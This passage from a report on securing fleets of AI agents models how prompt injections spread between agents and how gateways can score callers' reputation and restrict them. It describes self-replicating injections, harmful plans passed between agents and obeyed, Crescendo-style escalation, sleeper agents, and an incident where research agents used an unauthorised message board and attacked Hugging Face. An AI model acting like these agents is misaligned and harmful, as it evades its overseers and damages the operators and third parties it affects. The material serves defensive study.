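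*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports a related finding that OpenAI published on 25 September 2026. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, to help make them safer. In simulations, it found injections that made an agent carry out a harmful task and copy the injection into an email, a file or a chat message. In one example, an agent that had to reply to an email included the whole original message, so the reply carried the attack to the recipient.

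The email and file tests used research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and a chat test on Slack used GPT-5.5. In every published example a single agent reproduced the injection, and OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tool calls. The tests show that an automated search can find text that current models will copy. For the attack to spread, a second agent would have to read the copy and obey it, and the examples don't measure how often that would happen. Cross reports that OpenAI is now training its models against this kind of copying.

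A much larger group of agents caused real harm in July 2026, when agents from an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to one of its own research models, which was using misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks, so this was not a prompt-injection worm.

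### The threshold for dying out

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. Suppose a compromised agent contacts *c* other agents an hour, each contact succeeds with probability *p*, and the gateway restricts the agent after *D* hours. The agent makes *c* × *D* contacts before the restriction, and a share *p* of them succeed:

*R* ≈ *c* × *p* × *D*

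If *R* is below 1, each generation of compromised agents is on average smaller than the one before, and the attack dies out. To keep *R* below 1, the gateway must act within 1/(*c* × *p*) hours. With *c* = 4 and *p* = 0.25, a compromised agent compromises one more agent every hour, so *D* must be under one hour.

Papadopoulos and colleagues state the same rule in terms of meetings instead of time. If *p* is the attack's success rate per meeting, the attack tends to grow when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. At their success rates, the threshold is about two meetings when the instructions are in the startup file and about six when they are in another file. At four meetings an hour and a 55 per cent success rate, the gateway would have about 27 minutes to block each infected agent if it is to keep the attack from growing.

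Getting just under the threshold doesn't help much. The expected total number of compromised agents, including the first, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *R*) when *R* is below 1. With *c* = 4 and *p* = 0.25 in a large fleet, this gives:

| Time until restriction | *R* | Expected total compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 30 minutes | 0.5 | 2 |
| 45 minutes | 0.75 | 4 |
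| 54 minutes | 0.9 | 10 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | no finite limit |

Above the threshold, an attack can still die out by chance, because the first agent may compromise no others. If contacts come at random times and *R* is 2, the attack dies out by itself about one time in five.

*D* is measured from when the attacker compromises the agent, which may be long before the first security event. An asymptomatic carrier, like those in *AgentWorm*, may never produce one, in which case *D* has no limit. The restriction must also stop the agent from reaching others. Zha and Wang found that agents without permission to write files could still relay an attack, so taking away that tool would leave *c* unchanged. If the gateway later lifts the restriction while the instructions are still in the startup file, the agent can start spreading the attack again.

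In Microsoft's test, *R* was close to the threshold of 1 for a different reason. Each agent forwarded the message to one other agent at a time and nearly every transfer worked, so the message kept moving without multiplying. A gateway that took an hour to restrict an agent would almost certainly have acted too late, whereas a cap on actions limited the number of contacts from the start.

### Where the formula fails

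The formula assumes a large fleet in which every contact reaches a clean agent. In the invented company, a compromised agent has only five others to attack. Once two of those are compromised, two in five of its random contacts have no effect, and an *R* of 1.5 falls to 0.9. Small fleets therefore run out of targets quickly, but an attack can still do harm. Even with *R* at 0.5, an attack on a fleet of six could be expected to compromise nearly two agents, and one of those might be the finance agent.

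The formula also treats every contact as an independent draw. A success rate of 25 per cent could mean that every agent gives in a quarter of the time, or that a quarter of agents always give in and the rest never do. In the second case, repeated attempts on the same resistant agent fail, and the attack spreads less than the formula predicts. Repeated attempts can also help an attack spread, as in *AgentWorm*, where retries won over many agents that had first refused.

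The success rate *p* may change as the message travels. The drifting ideologies lost their content when agents paraphrased them, and the same loss would weaken a harmful attack with each hop. Selection could instead strengthen an attack, since the versions that spread best are copied most. A value of *p* measured on the first hop may therefore be wrong by the tenth.

Finally, *c* is an average, which can be misleading when agents differ. Suppose a company has many mail and finance agents. Each compromised mail agent compromises two finance agents on average, each compromised finance agent compromises 0.3 mail agents, and neither kind compromises agents of its own kind. The simple average of 2 and 0.3 is 1.15, which suggests that the attack grows. But over two steps, one compromised mail agent leads to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 new compromised mail agents, so the attack shrinks.

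### The epidemic study

Wu and colleagues at Tencent derive the same formula from the mathematics of how diseases spread. They define *R* as the number of handoffs an agent makes while compromised, multiplied by the probability that a recipient adopts the harmful plan. For fleets with several kinds of agent, they use a next-generation matrix, a table that lists, for each kind of compromised agent, how many agents of each kind it will compromise. The attack can grow if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which each generation multiplies in the long run, is above 1. In the example of mail and finance agents, this eigenvalue is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77.

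In their account, an agent may come up with a forbidden shortcut without any attacker, and others may copy it. If agents come up with one on average once in 10,000 decisions, a fleet that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one such start. This is a problem for a reputation system, because there may be no malicious caller to restrict.

The experiments measured only whether an agent continues a harmful plan that it receives. The researchers built 20 scenarios, in areas such as refunds, medical privacy and software releases, and ran each under three conditions: an ordinary task, a direct request for the harmful act, and a record of half-finished work in which another model had already prepared the harmful tool call. In the third condition, the only new instruction was to continue.

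The four models in the main test did harm in 0 to 5 per cent of scenarios with ordinary tasks and in 40 to 95 per cent with the half-finished work. All four did harm more often with the half-finished work than with the direct request, by 5 to 45 percentage points. GLM-5.3, for example, carried out 20 per cent of the direct requests and 55 per cent of the inherited ones.

This bears on whether agents obey other agents more readily than they obey people, since the harmful goal was the same both times, but it doesn't settle the question. The record appeared as the agent's own earlier work, and it included evidence and a prepared action as well as a request. The prepared action seems to have mattered most. When the researchers cut the record short in tests with a smaller GLM model, all six harmful outcomes came from the 22 of the 60 cases that still contained a complete tool call. A gateway could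 therefore help prevent such attacks by checking every inherited tool call against the current caller's permissions.

These percentages aren't values of *R*, or even of *p* in a real fleet, because Wu and colleagues tested one handoff, ran each scenario once per condition and didn't observe any agent passing the plan to a third. They say contact rates, recovery times and *R* itself would have to be measured on a working fleet. Each model had only 20 ordinary tasks, so the true rate of harm could be nearly 14 per cent even where the test found none.

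They also checked public software for testing agents and found contacts that an operator might not expect. In mini-SWE-agent's default setup, a test run in one container could read a file from another run that was supposed to be separate. Turning off the container's network prevented this. Hidden links like this raise *c*, and a gateway can't count them if it doesn't carry their traffic.

### What the shape of the network does

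The connections between agents in a fleet determine which agents an attack can reach and how many times it must succeed to reach them. In the coding team, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared a network where the infected agent could message everyone with one where it could message only one colleague, who could then message the rest. Adoption was much lower in the second network because the attack usually stopped at the colleague. But the researchers had evolved the texts on the first network, so texts designed to spread through a colleague might have done better.

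Lee and Tiwari found a milder effect in a pipeline of agents that handled documents. Attacks succeeded about 20 per cent less often when each agent got only part of the message history, from the agents before it, than when all agents shared the full history. With partial histories, the attack stopped spreading if a single agent failed to pass on the attacker's text, whereas agents that shared the full history read that text even if an earlier agent had resisted it.

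A calculation for six agents shows how large the effect can be. Assume that each compromised agent tries each of its direct contacts once, with a 25 per cent chance of success:

| Network | Where the attack starts | Expected further agents compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected to everyone | Any agent | 2.5 |
| Five agents around an orchestrator | Orchestrator | 1.25 |
| Five agents around an orchestrator | One of the five | 0.5 |
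| Agents in a line | Agent at one end | 0.33 |

The orchestrator matters most in the second arrangement, because an attack that starts elsewhere has to pass through it to reach other agents. Restricting it quickly would protect those agents but halt most of the fleet's work. Because the orchestrator relays every agent's tasks, it will also tend to accumulate security events from all of them, even when it is innocent.

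Companies that give each agent a narrow role and few connections will slow most attacks, but they also give attackers more reason to build self-replicating ones. Self-replication becomes useful when the valuable agent has no outside contact and the attacker can reach it only through several others. Attackers have less need for it on an open forum, where, as Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, they can flood the site with posts because every agent can read them directly. They also have less need for it in many current coding teams, where control of one agent already gives access to the machine that all of them share.

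## How can security events be turned into a reputation score?

A gateway can assign each security event a number for its severity and combine each caller's numbers into a suspicion score, giving older events less weight. The higher this score, the lower the caller's reputation. The choice of formula can change which of two callers looks more dangerous, even when the log is the same.

### The vLLM proposal

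Chen and colleagues would log each security event against the bearer token that came with the request. They list five kinds of event:

- a refused tool call
- an escalation by a safety classifier, a small model that labels requests as safe or unsafe
- a failed identity check
- excessive use of resources
- content that the safety classifiers flag, or that HaluGate flags (HaluGate detects hallucinations in models' answers)

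Each record would name the token, the agent and the type of event. The router would then compute an exponential moving average of the events' severities, with decay over time. Each new value moves the score part of the way towards that value, so recent events count most. A caller with a low reputation would face restrictions as soon as they contacted a new agent, but would gradually gain wider access through safe use.

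Chen and colleagues call this average the caller's reputation, but it rises as events get more severe, so it measures suspicion. If severities run from 0 to 1, a gateway could use one minus the average as the reputation score.

The proposal includes no formula, severity values or decay rate for the score. Chen and colleagues class it as a research problem and cite studies of ordinary errors as evidence that it is feasible. In one study, a shared store of past errors made the faulty step in new errors up to 19.8 per cent easier to locate. In another, interventions based on known failure patterns raised the recovery rate from 33 to 90 per cent. These results suggest that failures recur in recognisable forms across sessions. Attacks are harder to recognise, because attackers can change their behaviour once they learn what the gateway logs.

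### Which events reflect on the caller?

Some of the five kinds of event depend more on the model than on the caller. HaluGate checks the model's answer, so a caller who asked a factual question and got a false answer would have a security event recorded against them. Resource use also depends on the model, since Chen and colleagues trace much runaway token use to hallucinations, wrong choices of tool and repeated failed attempts.

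*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software for governing agents, made by the author's company, Veldt Labs. The software counts hallucinations against the agent but gives them less weight than security violations, because they produce more false positives. An operator scoring callers would probably do better to leave hallucinations out.

Refused tool calls are better evidence, but their number depends on how the gateway works. When the supplier's clerk asks for a change of bank details, block mode produces a log entry. Rewrite mode probably doesn't, because it removes the payment tool beforehand. It may prevent more harm, but it leaves less evidence for the score.

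A low score can also cause new security events. Suppose a caller loses access to three tools because of a low reputation. Their usual requests may now lead to refused tool calls, which lower their reputation further. Chen and colleagues notice a similar loop in a related proposal, in which the router blocks a caller after a model declares that it will no longer deal with them. If each attempt to get past the block counted as a security event, the system could over-penalise people who were merely confused.

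Quadri avoids the loop by having the software's gates report misbehaviour but not use the resulting score to decide on requests. This also rules out the automatic restrictions that Chen and colleagues want. A gateway could keep those restrictions and still break the loop by ignoring refusals that the restrictions caused.

### A worked example

Chen and colleagues' description fits many formulas. A simple one is:

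new score = 0.7 × old score × 2<sup>−hours/24</sup> + 0.3 × severity

Severity runs from 0 to 1, and "hours" is the time since the previous event. The middle factor halves the old score every 24 hours. The constants and severities here are invented. A supplier's token at the example company starts with a suspicion score of 0:

| Time | Event | Severity | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Refused tool call | 0.2 | 0.06 |
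| Monday, 10:00 | Safety classifier flags a request | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Monday, 11:00 | Failed identity check | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Wednesday, 11:00 | None since Monday | – | 0.10 |

At 11:00 on Monday, for example, the old score contributes 0.7 × 0.22 × 0.97, or 0.15, and the new event contributes 0.24.

If the company restricts callers whose score is above 0.3, the supplier loses access after the failed identity check. The score falls back to 0.3 about nine hours later, and the supplier regains access without anyone investigating what happened.

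In the same example, a single event of the highest severity raises a clean score from 0 to only 0.3, so with that threshold even a major data leak could not trigger a restriction on its own. Giving new events more weight would fix this, but a single classifier mistake would then do more harm to an innocent caller. An operator could instead keep the average for ambiguous events and write a separate rule for the most severe ones.

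### Severity, decay and regained trust

Chen and colleagues leave open how to put different events on a common scale of severity, how fast the score should decay, and whether it is safe to let callers regain trust.

Security events have no common unit. A safety classifier outputs a confidence, so a request scored at 0.4 may not have been unsafe. A refused tool call certainly happened, but it may have been an honest mistake. A budget overrun is measured in tokens. Innocent callers also cause some events more often than others. For example, a developer testing new software might trigger refusals every day.

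Quadri offers a concrete scale, which applies to people, agents and automated services alike. Each starts with 50 points out of 100 and loses points for misconduct:

| Event | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Tool call refused because the caller lacks the required role | 2 |
| Action blocked by a policy | 2 |
| Attempt to use a tool outside the agent's approved list | 3 |
| Data leak | 10 |
| Attempt to reach another customer's data | 15 |

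Points return over time. A score below 40 counts as risky, and a score below 15 counts as blocked. Quadri says that KYA's weights rest on expert judgement and that nobody has calibrated them against real incidents. To do that, an operator would have to compare how often malicious and innocent callers cause each event. This would be hard for the example company because it has only ten malicious callers and doesn't know who they are.

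The decay rate determines how long a caller stays restricted. In the worked example, the score takes about one half-life to fall from 0.39 to 0.2. If the company set its threshold at 0.2, a one-hour half-life would let an attacker resume after about an hour, while a one-week half-life would keep an innocent supplier restricted for about a week. Chen and colleagues expect a caller's fleet-wide score to need a different decay rate from its score within one conversation, because an attack on several agents unfolds more slowly. This suggests a longer half-life for the fleet-wide score.

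Letting callers regain trust is risky because an attacker can behave well until he has the access he wants. How easily he can do this depends on how the formula treats harmless requests. If the gateway ignores them, only time lowers his suspicion score. If it records each one as an event of severity 0, a short script could reduce a score of 0.39 to about 0.01 in under a minute by sending ten harmless requests.

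The average also gives no credit for good conduct. Its lowest value is 0, so a customer with five years of safe use has the same score as a token the company issued this morning. Chen and colleagues want safe use to earn wider access, which they compare to an application gradually asking for more permissions. To do this, a gateway would also need to track something else, such as the token's age or the number of safe requests.

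### Many small events

Because the score is an average, it can't rise above the highest severity that goes into it. A caller who causes a hundred events of severity 0.2 will never score above 0.2. If the events come an hour apart, the score in the worked example levels off at 0.19, half the score the supplier reached with three events.

This matters for attacks such as Crescendo, in which the attacker leads a model towards a forbidden answer through a series of requests that each look harmless. Chen and colleagues propose using the same kind of average to catch this within a conversation. In their example, a safety classifier scores three consecutive turns at 0.4 each, just below its threshold of 0.5. They argue that together these turns amount to a real escalation.

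The average of three such turns can't exceed 0.4 either, so the threshold for the average has to be lower than the one for a single turn. With the weights from the worked example and no decay, the average is 0.12 after the first turn, 0.20 after the second and 0.26 after the third. A threshold of 0.25 would catch the attack at the third turn. It would also catch a nurse after six turns of questions about drug doses that scored 0.3 each.

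A decaying sum handles repetition differently:

new score = old score × 2<sup>−hours/24</sup> + severity

A hundred events of severity 0.2, one per hour, now give a score of 6.6, compared with 1.6 for the supplier's three events. Quadri's points work similarly. Eighteen refusals at 2 points each would take a caller from 50 points to 14, which is in the blocked range, if they came too quickly for the caller to regain any points.

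A sum penalizes callers for doing more work. A customer who sends a thousand requests a day will cause more false alarms than one who sends ten, even if both are innocent. An operator could divide the sum by the number of requests, but an attacker could then hide a few harmful requests among many harmless ones.

Some formulas track severity and repetition separately. Chen and colleagues cite one that scores a single conversation by combining the highest risk of any turn, the share of risky turns and the variety of risks. In a test on 10,654 conversations, it caught 90.8 per cent of attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless conversations. KYA also raises an alert when a type of event becomes much more frequent than it was over the previous hour. This would catch a sudden burst, but not an attacker who makes one attempt an hour.

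### Several kinds of event

Quadri uses another formula to score an agent's recent misbehaviour. For each kind of event *s*, it takes the number of occurrences *c*<sub>s</sub> in the last 24 hours and a weight *w*<sub>s</sub>:

score = the sum of *w*<sub>s</sub> × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *c*<sub>s</sub>) over all kinds of event, up to a maximum of 50

The logarithm makes each repetition count for less than the one before. With a weight of 1, one event adds 1 point, three add a total of 2 and seven add a total of 3, so a very busy agent doesn't reach the maximum through volume alone.

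Quadri claims that the formula therefore raises an agent's score more for different kinds of event than for repeats of one kind. In the paper's example, an agent that tries one unapproved tool and leaks personal data once gets a higher score than an agent that tries unapproved tools ten times. This is wrong with equal weights, because the first agent scores log<sub>2</sub>2 + log<sub>2</sub>2 = 2 and the second scores log<sub>2</sub>11 = 3.46.

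The claim holds only if a data leak weighs at least 2.5 times as much as an attempt to use an unapproved tool. If the formula used the deductions of 10 and 3 points as its weights, the agent with one event of each kind would score 13 and the agent with ten tool attempts would score 10.4, so Quadri would be right about this example. But an agent with ten data leaks would score 34.6, far more than the agent with one event of each kind. With equal weights, the logarithm does ensure that the same number of events scores higher when they are spread over several kinds. Five events of one kind and five of another score 5.2, compared with 3.46 for ten of the same kind.

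The formulas can be compared on two callers. One is the supplier, with three events of different kinds an hour apart. The other is a caller with a hundred events of severity 0.2, all of the same kind and also an hour apart. The logarithmic formula here uses the severities as weights, and its 24-hour window contains only the last 24 of the hundred events:

| Formula | Three mixed events | A hundred mild events |
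|---|---|---|
| Average with decay | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Sum with decay | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Logarithm of counts | 1.6 | 0.93 |

The scales differ, so scores can only be compared within a row. The average and the logarithm rank the supplier as more suspicious, but the sum ranks the other caller as far more suspicious. The right order depends on what the events were. A hundred mild events could come from a patient attacker or from a badly configured program that keeps requesting a file it isn't allowed to read.

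### Good evidence against bad

The formulas so far mostly count misconduct. Another family weighs good conduct against bad, and goes back to *The Beta Reputation System*, a 2002 paper by Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail about trust between strangers in online commerce. The system keeps two numbers, α for good evidence and β for bad, which both start at 1. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible rate of good conduct is. The trust score is the mean of that curve:

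trust = α / (α + β)

After eight good interactions and two bad ones, α is 9, β is 3 and trust is 0.75. The original version also gave old evidence less weight, depending on how many newer pieces of evidence had arrived.

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this rule to find sleeper agents, which behave well until triggered. A safe interaction adds 1 to α, and an unsafe one adds a penalty much larger than 1 to β. Both amounts are larger for critical tasks, such as writing code. Each agent starts with a trust score of 1.0, and the system isolates any agent whose score falls below a threshold such as 0.3.

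Li and colleagues argue that with a heavy penalty a single malicious act can make trust collapse, while recovery takes a long run of good behaviour. Whether it does collapse depends on the agent's history. Suppose the penalty is 10, α equals the number of safe interactions, and β starts at 0, which gives the starting trust of 1.0:

| Safe interactions so far | Trust after one unsafe act | Unsafe acts needed to fall below 0.3 |
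|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 47 |

An agent with a long clean record could therefore attack many times before the system isolated it, and a sleeper agent is built to acquire such a record. A penalty above 467 would isolate the agent with 200 safe interactions after one unsafe act, but also after one false alarm.

Decay is a better fix because it limits how much credit an agent can build up. The DynaTrust formula has no decay. If good evidence had a half-life of three days and an agent had ten safe interactions a day, α would level off at about 43, however long the agent had been running. The agent's score would then fall below 0.3 after 11 unsafe acts in quick succession.

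### Callers with short histories

A score based on two requests is less reliable than one based on two thousand, and the formulas treat new callers very differently.

Jamshidi (2026), in *SGTO-MAS*, describes a system that chooses which agents should work on a query. Its trust score is also an exponential moving average, but of good conduct minus bad, so a high value means that the agent is trusted. The system then corrects the score for the number of interactions *n*:

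corrected trust = trust × (1 − e<sup>−*n*/ς</sup>)

The constant ς sets how quickly an agent can earn full trust. If ς is 10, an agent with perfect conduct has a corrected trust of 0.10 after one interaction, 0.63 after ten and 0.95 after thirty. An agent with five perfect interactions scores 0.39, while an agent with thirty interactions and an uncorrected trust of 0.5 scores 0.48.

This is reasonable when a system can choose among twenty agents, as Jamshidi's does, because it can pick an experienced one. A gateway can't choose its callers. If it used the same correction, every new customer would start out restricted, but an attacker would also gain little by swapping a token with a bad record for a new one.

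Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, pull uncertain scores towards the middle instead. Their system, Cairn, uses the Beta rule with a half-life of three days. It measures how much evidence *n* remains after decay and combines two numbers:

confidence = *n* / (*n* + 3)

score = confidence × trust + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

If something new receives one rating of 0, the worst possible, its trust falls to 0.33. But the confidence is only 0.25, so the score drops from 0.5 to 0.46. Ten such ratings at once would lower the score to 0.18. Chard and colleagues also report the confidence alongside the score, so a user can tell something unknown from something mediocre.

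| Rule | Score at the start | Treatment of newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the worked example | Suspicion of 0 | Fully trusted |
| Li and colleagues | Trust of 1.0 | Fully trusted |
| Quadri, points | 50 out of 100 | Neutral |
| Chard and colleagues | 0.5, with confidence 0 | Unknown |
| Jamshidi | Near 0 | Untrusted |

Reporting the confidence separately seems the most useful of these choices for a gateway. The gateway could let a new customer with a score of 0.5 and no history look up an invoice immediately, but ask for more evidence before letting them change bank details.

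### Ratings that agents submit

Cairn also differs from the vLLM proposal in that its evidence comes from agents' ratings, while a gateway logs events such as a refusal or a failed identity check. In Cairn, agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before they use it and afterwards submit a rating from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless. The rating counts half as much if the agent inspected the thing without using it.

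Agents can report harm that a gateway would miss. If the finance agent pays a false invoice with a tool it has permission to use, the gateway logs an approved call. An agent that later checks the accounts could find the fraud and give the supplier a bad rating. Cairn doesn't rate callers, but the same method could be used to rate them.

Ratings can be false. Chard and colleagues simulated a rating system with agents that lied, slandered others, colluded or behaved well before turning bad, and averaged the results over 100 runs. When raters were honest, the scores closely matched agents' true accuracy, with an average error of 0.017. Before the simulation ended, the system also caught 95 per cent of the agents that turned bad.

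The system failed suddenly when dishonest raters became numerous. Slanderers, who rated every other agent 0, did almost no harm as a small minority, but as they approached half the population, the system flagged nearly all the honest agents as bad. Groups of colluding agents also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority.

A refused call stays in a gateway's log whatever other agents claim, so the log doesn't depend on a majority the way ratings do. An operator could use both, letting ratings prompt a closer look but restricting a caller only when the log supports the ratings.

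Cairn can also produce ratings automatically. After each tool call, a small model reads an excerpt of the result and scores it. The model is supposed to give 0 to any text that tries to issue instructions. But it must read an attacker's text to rate it, and Chard and colleagues acknowledge that short phrases in such text can sway a model acting as a judge.

DynaTrust uses a small model to screen each instruction that one agent sends another. If an instruction looks doubtful or harmful, a jury of trusted agents, chosen because their roles fit the task, votes on whether it is harmful. Each vote is weighted by the juror's trust score multiplied by its stated confidence. The verdict changes the sender's trust score. A compromised juror with a good record could claim full confidence every time, so the method needs enough honest jurors to outvote it.

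Restricting agents with low scores can also cut off the evidence about them. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, Cairn identified liars almost perfectly when agents chose their partners at random, and nearly as well when they favoured partners with high scores. When agents refused to deal with anyone below a fixed score, detection fell from 1.00 to 0.07 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The low-scoring agents received no more requests, so nobody could submit new ratings of them.

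A gateway that completely blocked callers with low reputation scores would log no new events for them, so their suspicion scores would decay and an attacker could return with what looked like a clean record. If the gateway instead gave these callers limited access, it would keep collecting evidence about them. It could also log requests from blocked callers without acting on those requests.

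## What can a gateway restrict when a caller's score is low?

A gateway can take tools away from a low-scoring caller, send the caller's requests to a more cautious model, cut the caller's budget, and alert the owner of the agent involved. Chen and colleagues propose all four but don't say how low a score should be to trigger each one. Gateways and model providers already use several of these measures, though often without a score.

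### Tools

Refusing a tool is the most direct restriction, because it works even if an attacker has manipulated the model. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, can refuse a tool before or after the model responds. LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Tokyo when the rules forbid the weather tool. In block mode, the request fails with an error that names the tool, while in rewrite mode the model answers that it can't fetch live weather.

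An innocent caller who gets an error knows what happened and can complain. But the error in LiteLLM's example has code 500, which normally means a server fault, and many programs retry when they see it. If the gateway logged each retry as another refused tool call, the caller's score would keep falling. Returning the refusal to the model, as in the clerk's case, avoids the misleading error code. Rewrite mode causes fewer failures, but the caller can't easily tell a restriction from an ordinary limit of the model.

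A gateway that rewrites the tool list should also check every call the model proposes. A prompt injection can name a tool that is missing from the list, and the agent's software may run that tool if the model proposes the call.

A gateway can also block some uses of a tool and allow others. According to Chen and colleagues, LiteLLM's rules can match a call's arguments as well as the tool's name, so the example company could let a supplier look up only invoices whose numbers begin with the supplier's own code.

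Agents sometimes work better with shorter tool lists. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which showing the model only the tools relevant to each step cut the text it had to read by about 95 per cent and improved its choice of tools by 32 per cent. Security restrictions can't be relied on to bring the same benefit, because they remove the riskiest tools, and the caller may need one of them.

### Models

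A more cautious model helps when a caller could do harm with allowed tools. If the support agent may send emails, removing its payment tool won't stop a caller from asking it to write a deceptive email, but a model trained to be careful might refuse.

For an innocent caller, this means more refusals and perhaps worse answers. If the gateway changes models during a conversation, the new model also has to process the whole conversation again, because it can't use the old model's cached work. Chen and colleagues also cite measurements in which such a change raised or lowered performance by 4 to 13 percentage points.

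The change may also come too late. If an attacker has spent turns 2 to 5 setting up an attack, the safer model will still read those turns when it takes over at turn 6. Chen and colleagues suggest cutting the conversation back to the first suspicious turn and continuing from there. This removes the attacker's text, but an innocent caller loses part of the conversation. The supporting evidence comes from question-answering with a search tool, where cutting and regenerating raised accuracy by 5 to 5.5 percentage points, so it doesn't show that the method stops attacks.

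OpenAI has rerouted suspicious users, but to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that monitors for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was weaker at cyber tasks. This makes sense when the danger is what a user could build with the model's help, but less sense when an attacker might trick an agent into misusing its tools, since a weaker model may be easier to trick. The results in *Mind Viruses* showed that capability is a poor guide to how easily a model is tricked, so an operator would need to test the fallback model against prompt injections before relying on it.

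### Budgets

A budget can stop an attack that no filter recognises, as the fixed limit on actions did in Microsoft's test. It works best when the gateway adds up a caller's use across all agents. If each of the company's six agents allowed a caller 50,000 tokens a day, a caller could use 300,000 by going to all six. Chen and colleagues propose comparing each bearer token's total with a single limit, set in either tokens or tool calls.

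They would also compare each session's token use with that of similar sessions at the same turn. The gateway would act when a session reached three times the 90th percentile, the amount that 90 per cent of sessions stay below. If 90 per cent of sessions had used less than 30,000 tokens by turn 6, the gateway would step in at 90,000. If it used the median instead, and the median was 10,000, it would step in at 30,000 and interrupt one ordinary session in ten.

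The gateway would then go through four steps, moving to the next if the session kept growing:

1. Offer the model fewer tools.
2. Compress the conversation history.
3. Send the next turn to a cheaper model.
4. End the session and tell the orchestrator that the budget has run out.

Compression may do little harm to an innocent caller. Chen and colleagues cite a method that reduced peak token use by 26 to 54 per cent while keeping more than 95 per cent of the original accuracy. Ending the session is much worse because it can lose the work on a long, legitimate programming task. The third step can also conflict with the model restriction, since one rule selects the cheapest model and the other the safest. The safest model should take priority when the caller is suspicious.

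Token budgets are less useful against slow attacks. The nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux used only about 60,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues cite it as a reason for per-caller budgets, but a single ordinary task can use as much because every model call resends the whole context. With a system prompt of 4,000 tokens and tool results of 500 tokens each, a task of ten calls sends the prompt ten times, for 40,000 tokens, plus 22,500 tokens of earlier results. A daily budget that allowed one such task would never have stopped the two agents. A limit on consecutive messages between agents would have worked better.

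### Alerts and memory

Chen and colleagues would alert the agent's owner through a side channel that bypasses the agent, such as a text message, because a compromised mail agent could delete a warning sent to the inbox it manages. The alert should name the caller and the type of event without quoting the suspicious text, in case the owner's agent reads the alert and obeys that text.

An alert doesn't restrict an innocent caller, but it takes up the owner's time and prevents no harm until someone acts on it. A pause for human review can disrupt the caller more, especially when the caller is a program. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model may flag legitimate activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT or Codex may then ask the user to review the action, while a task sent through the API, the interface for other software,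 stops.

A gateway could also keep a low-scoring caller's messages out of the agent's long-term memory. Chen and colleagues propose this for everyone except the owner, not as a restriction for low scores. It would also work well for low scores, because without it an attacker could leave an instruction that remains in memory after their score recovers. An innocent caller would lose only some convenience, such as having the agent remember their preferences.

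### One supplier in three score bands

The supplier from the earlier worked example shows how a gateway could combine these restrictions. The bands and limits below are invented, and the reputation score is one minus the suspicion score.

| Restriction | Score above 0.8 | Score from 0.7 to 0.8 | Score below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance agent's tools | Look up own invoices, upload invoices, edit contact details | Look up and upload invoices | Look up invoices |
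| Other agents the supplier can reach | Mail, calendar, support | Support | None |
| Model | Usual | Usual | Safety-specialised |
| Tokens per day over all agents | 200,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Messages saved to agents' memory | Yes | No | No |
| Alert to the agent's owner | None | Daily summary | Immediate |

At 09:00 on Monday, the gateway refuses the clerk's request to change the supplier's bank details. The score falls from 1 to 0.94, and nothing else changes. At 10:00 a safety classifier flags a request and the score falls to 0.78. The clerk can still upload an invoice, but can't edit contact details or reach the mail and calendar agents. The failed identity check at 11:00 lowers the score to 0.61, and the clerk can then only look up invoices. The 50,000 tokens allow five look-ups a day, assuming two model calls per look-up and the same prompt and tool results as before.

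If nothing else happens, the score returns to 0.7 at about 20:00 and to 0.8 at about 10:00 on Tuesday. By then, an innocent supplier would have been unable to upload invoices for nine hours and unable to edit contact details for a full day. A fraudster could still have uploaded a false invoice at 10:30. The company could prevent that by allowing uploads only above 0.8, but it would then turn away more honest suppliers.

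The supplier can't change bank details in any score band, because the clerk's role doesn't allow it and the score can only take permissions away. If good conduct also widens access, as Chen and colleagues want, it should do so only within the role's limits, so that an attacker can't earn a dangerous permission.

### Graded restriction or a single cut-off

Graded restriction makes sense because tools differ in how much harm they can do. Suppose a gateway could estimate the probability *p* that a caller is malicious. Refusing a tool prevents a harm *H* if the caller is malicious and causes a cost *C* if the caller is innocent. The refusal is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means:

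*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

With invented costs, the company gets very different thresholds:

| Tool | Harm if the caller is malicious | Cost of refusing an innocent caller | Refuse when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an invoice | £100 | £10 | 9% |
| Upload an invoice | £1,000 | £10 | 1% |
| Change bank details | £20,000 | £10 | 0.05% |

With a single cut-off, the gateway has to use the same probability for all three. If the cut-off were 9 per cent, a caller with a 5 per cent chance of being a fraudster could upload invoices. If it were 1 per cent, the gateway would refuse invoice look-ups to callers who are very probably innocent.

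The threshold for changing bank details is lower still. Ten of the company's 10,000 callers are malicious, so even a caller with no record has a *p* of 0.1 per cent, which is above the threshold. The company should therefore require a second check for every change of bank details, whatever the caller's score.

The calculation needs the probability that the caller is malicious. The company would have to estimate that probability for each reputation score from past cases, because a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 30 per cent chance that the caller is malicious.

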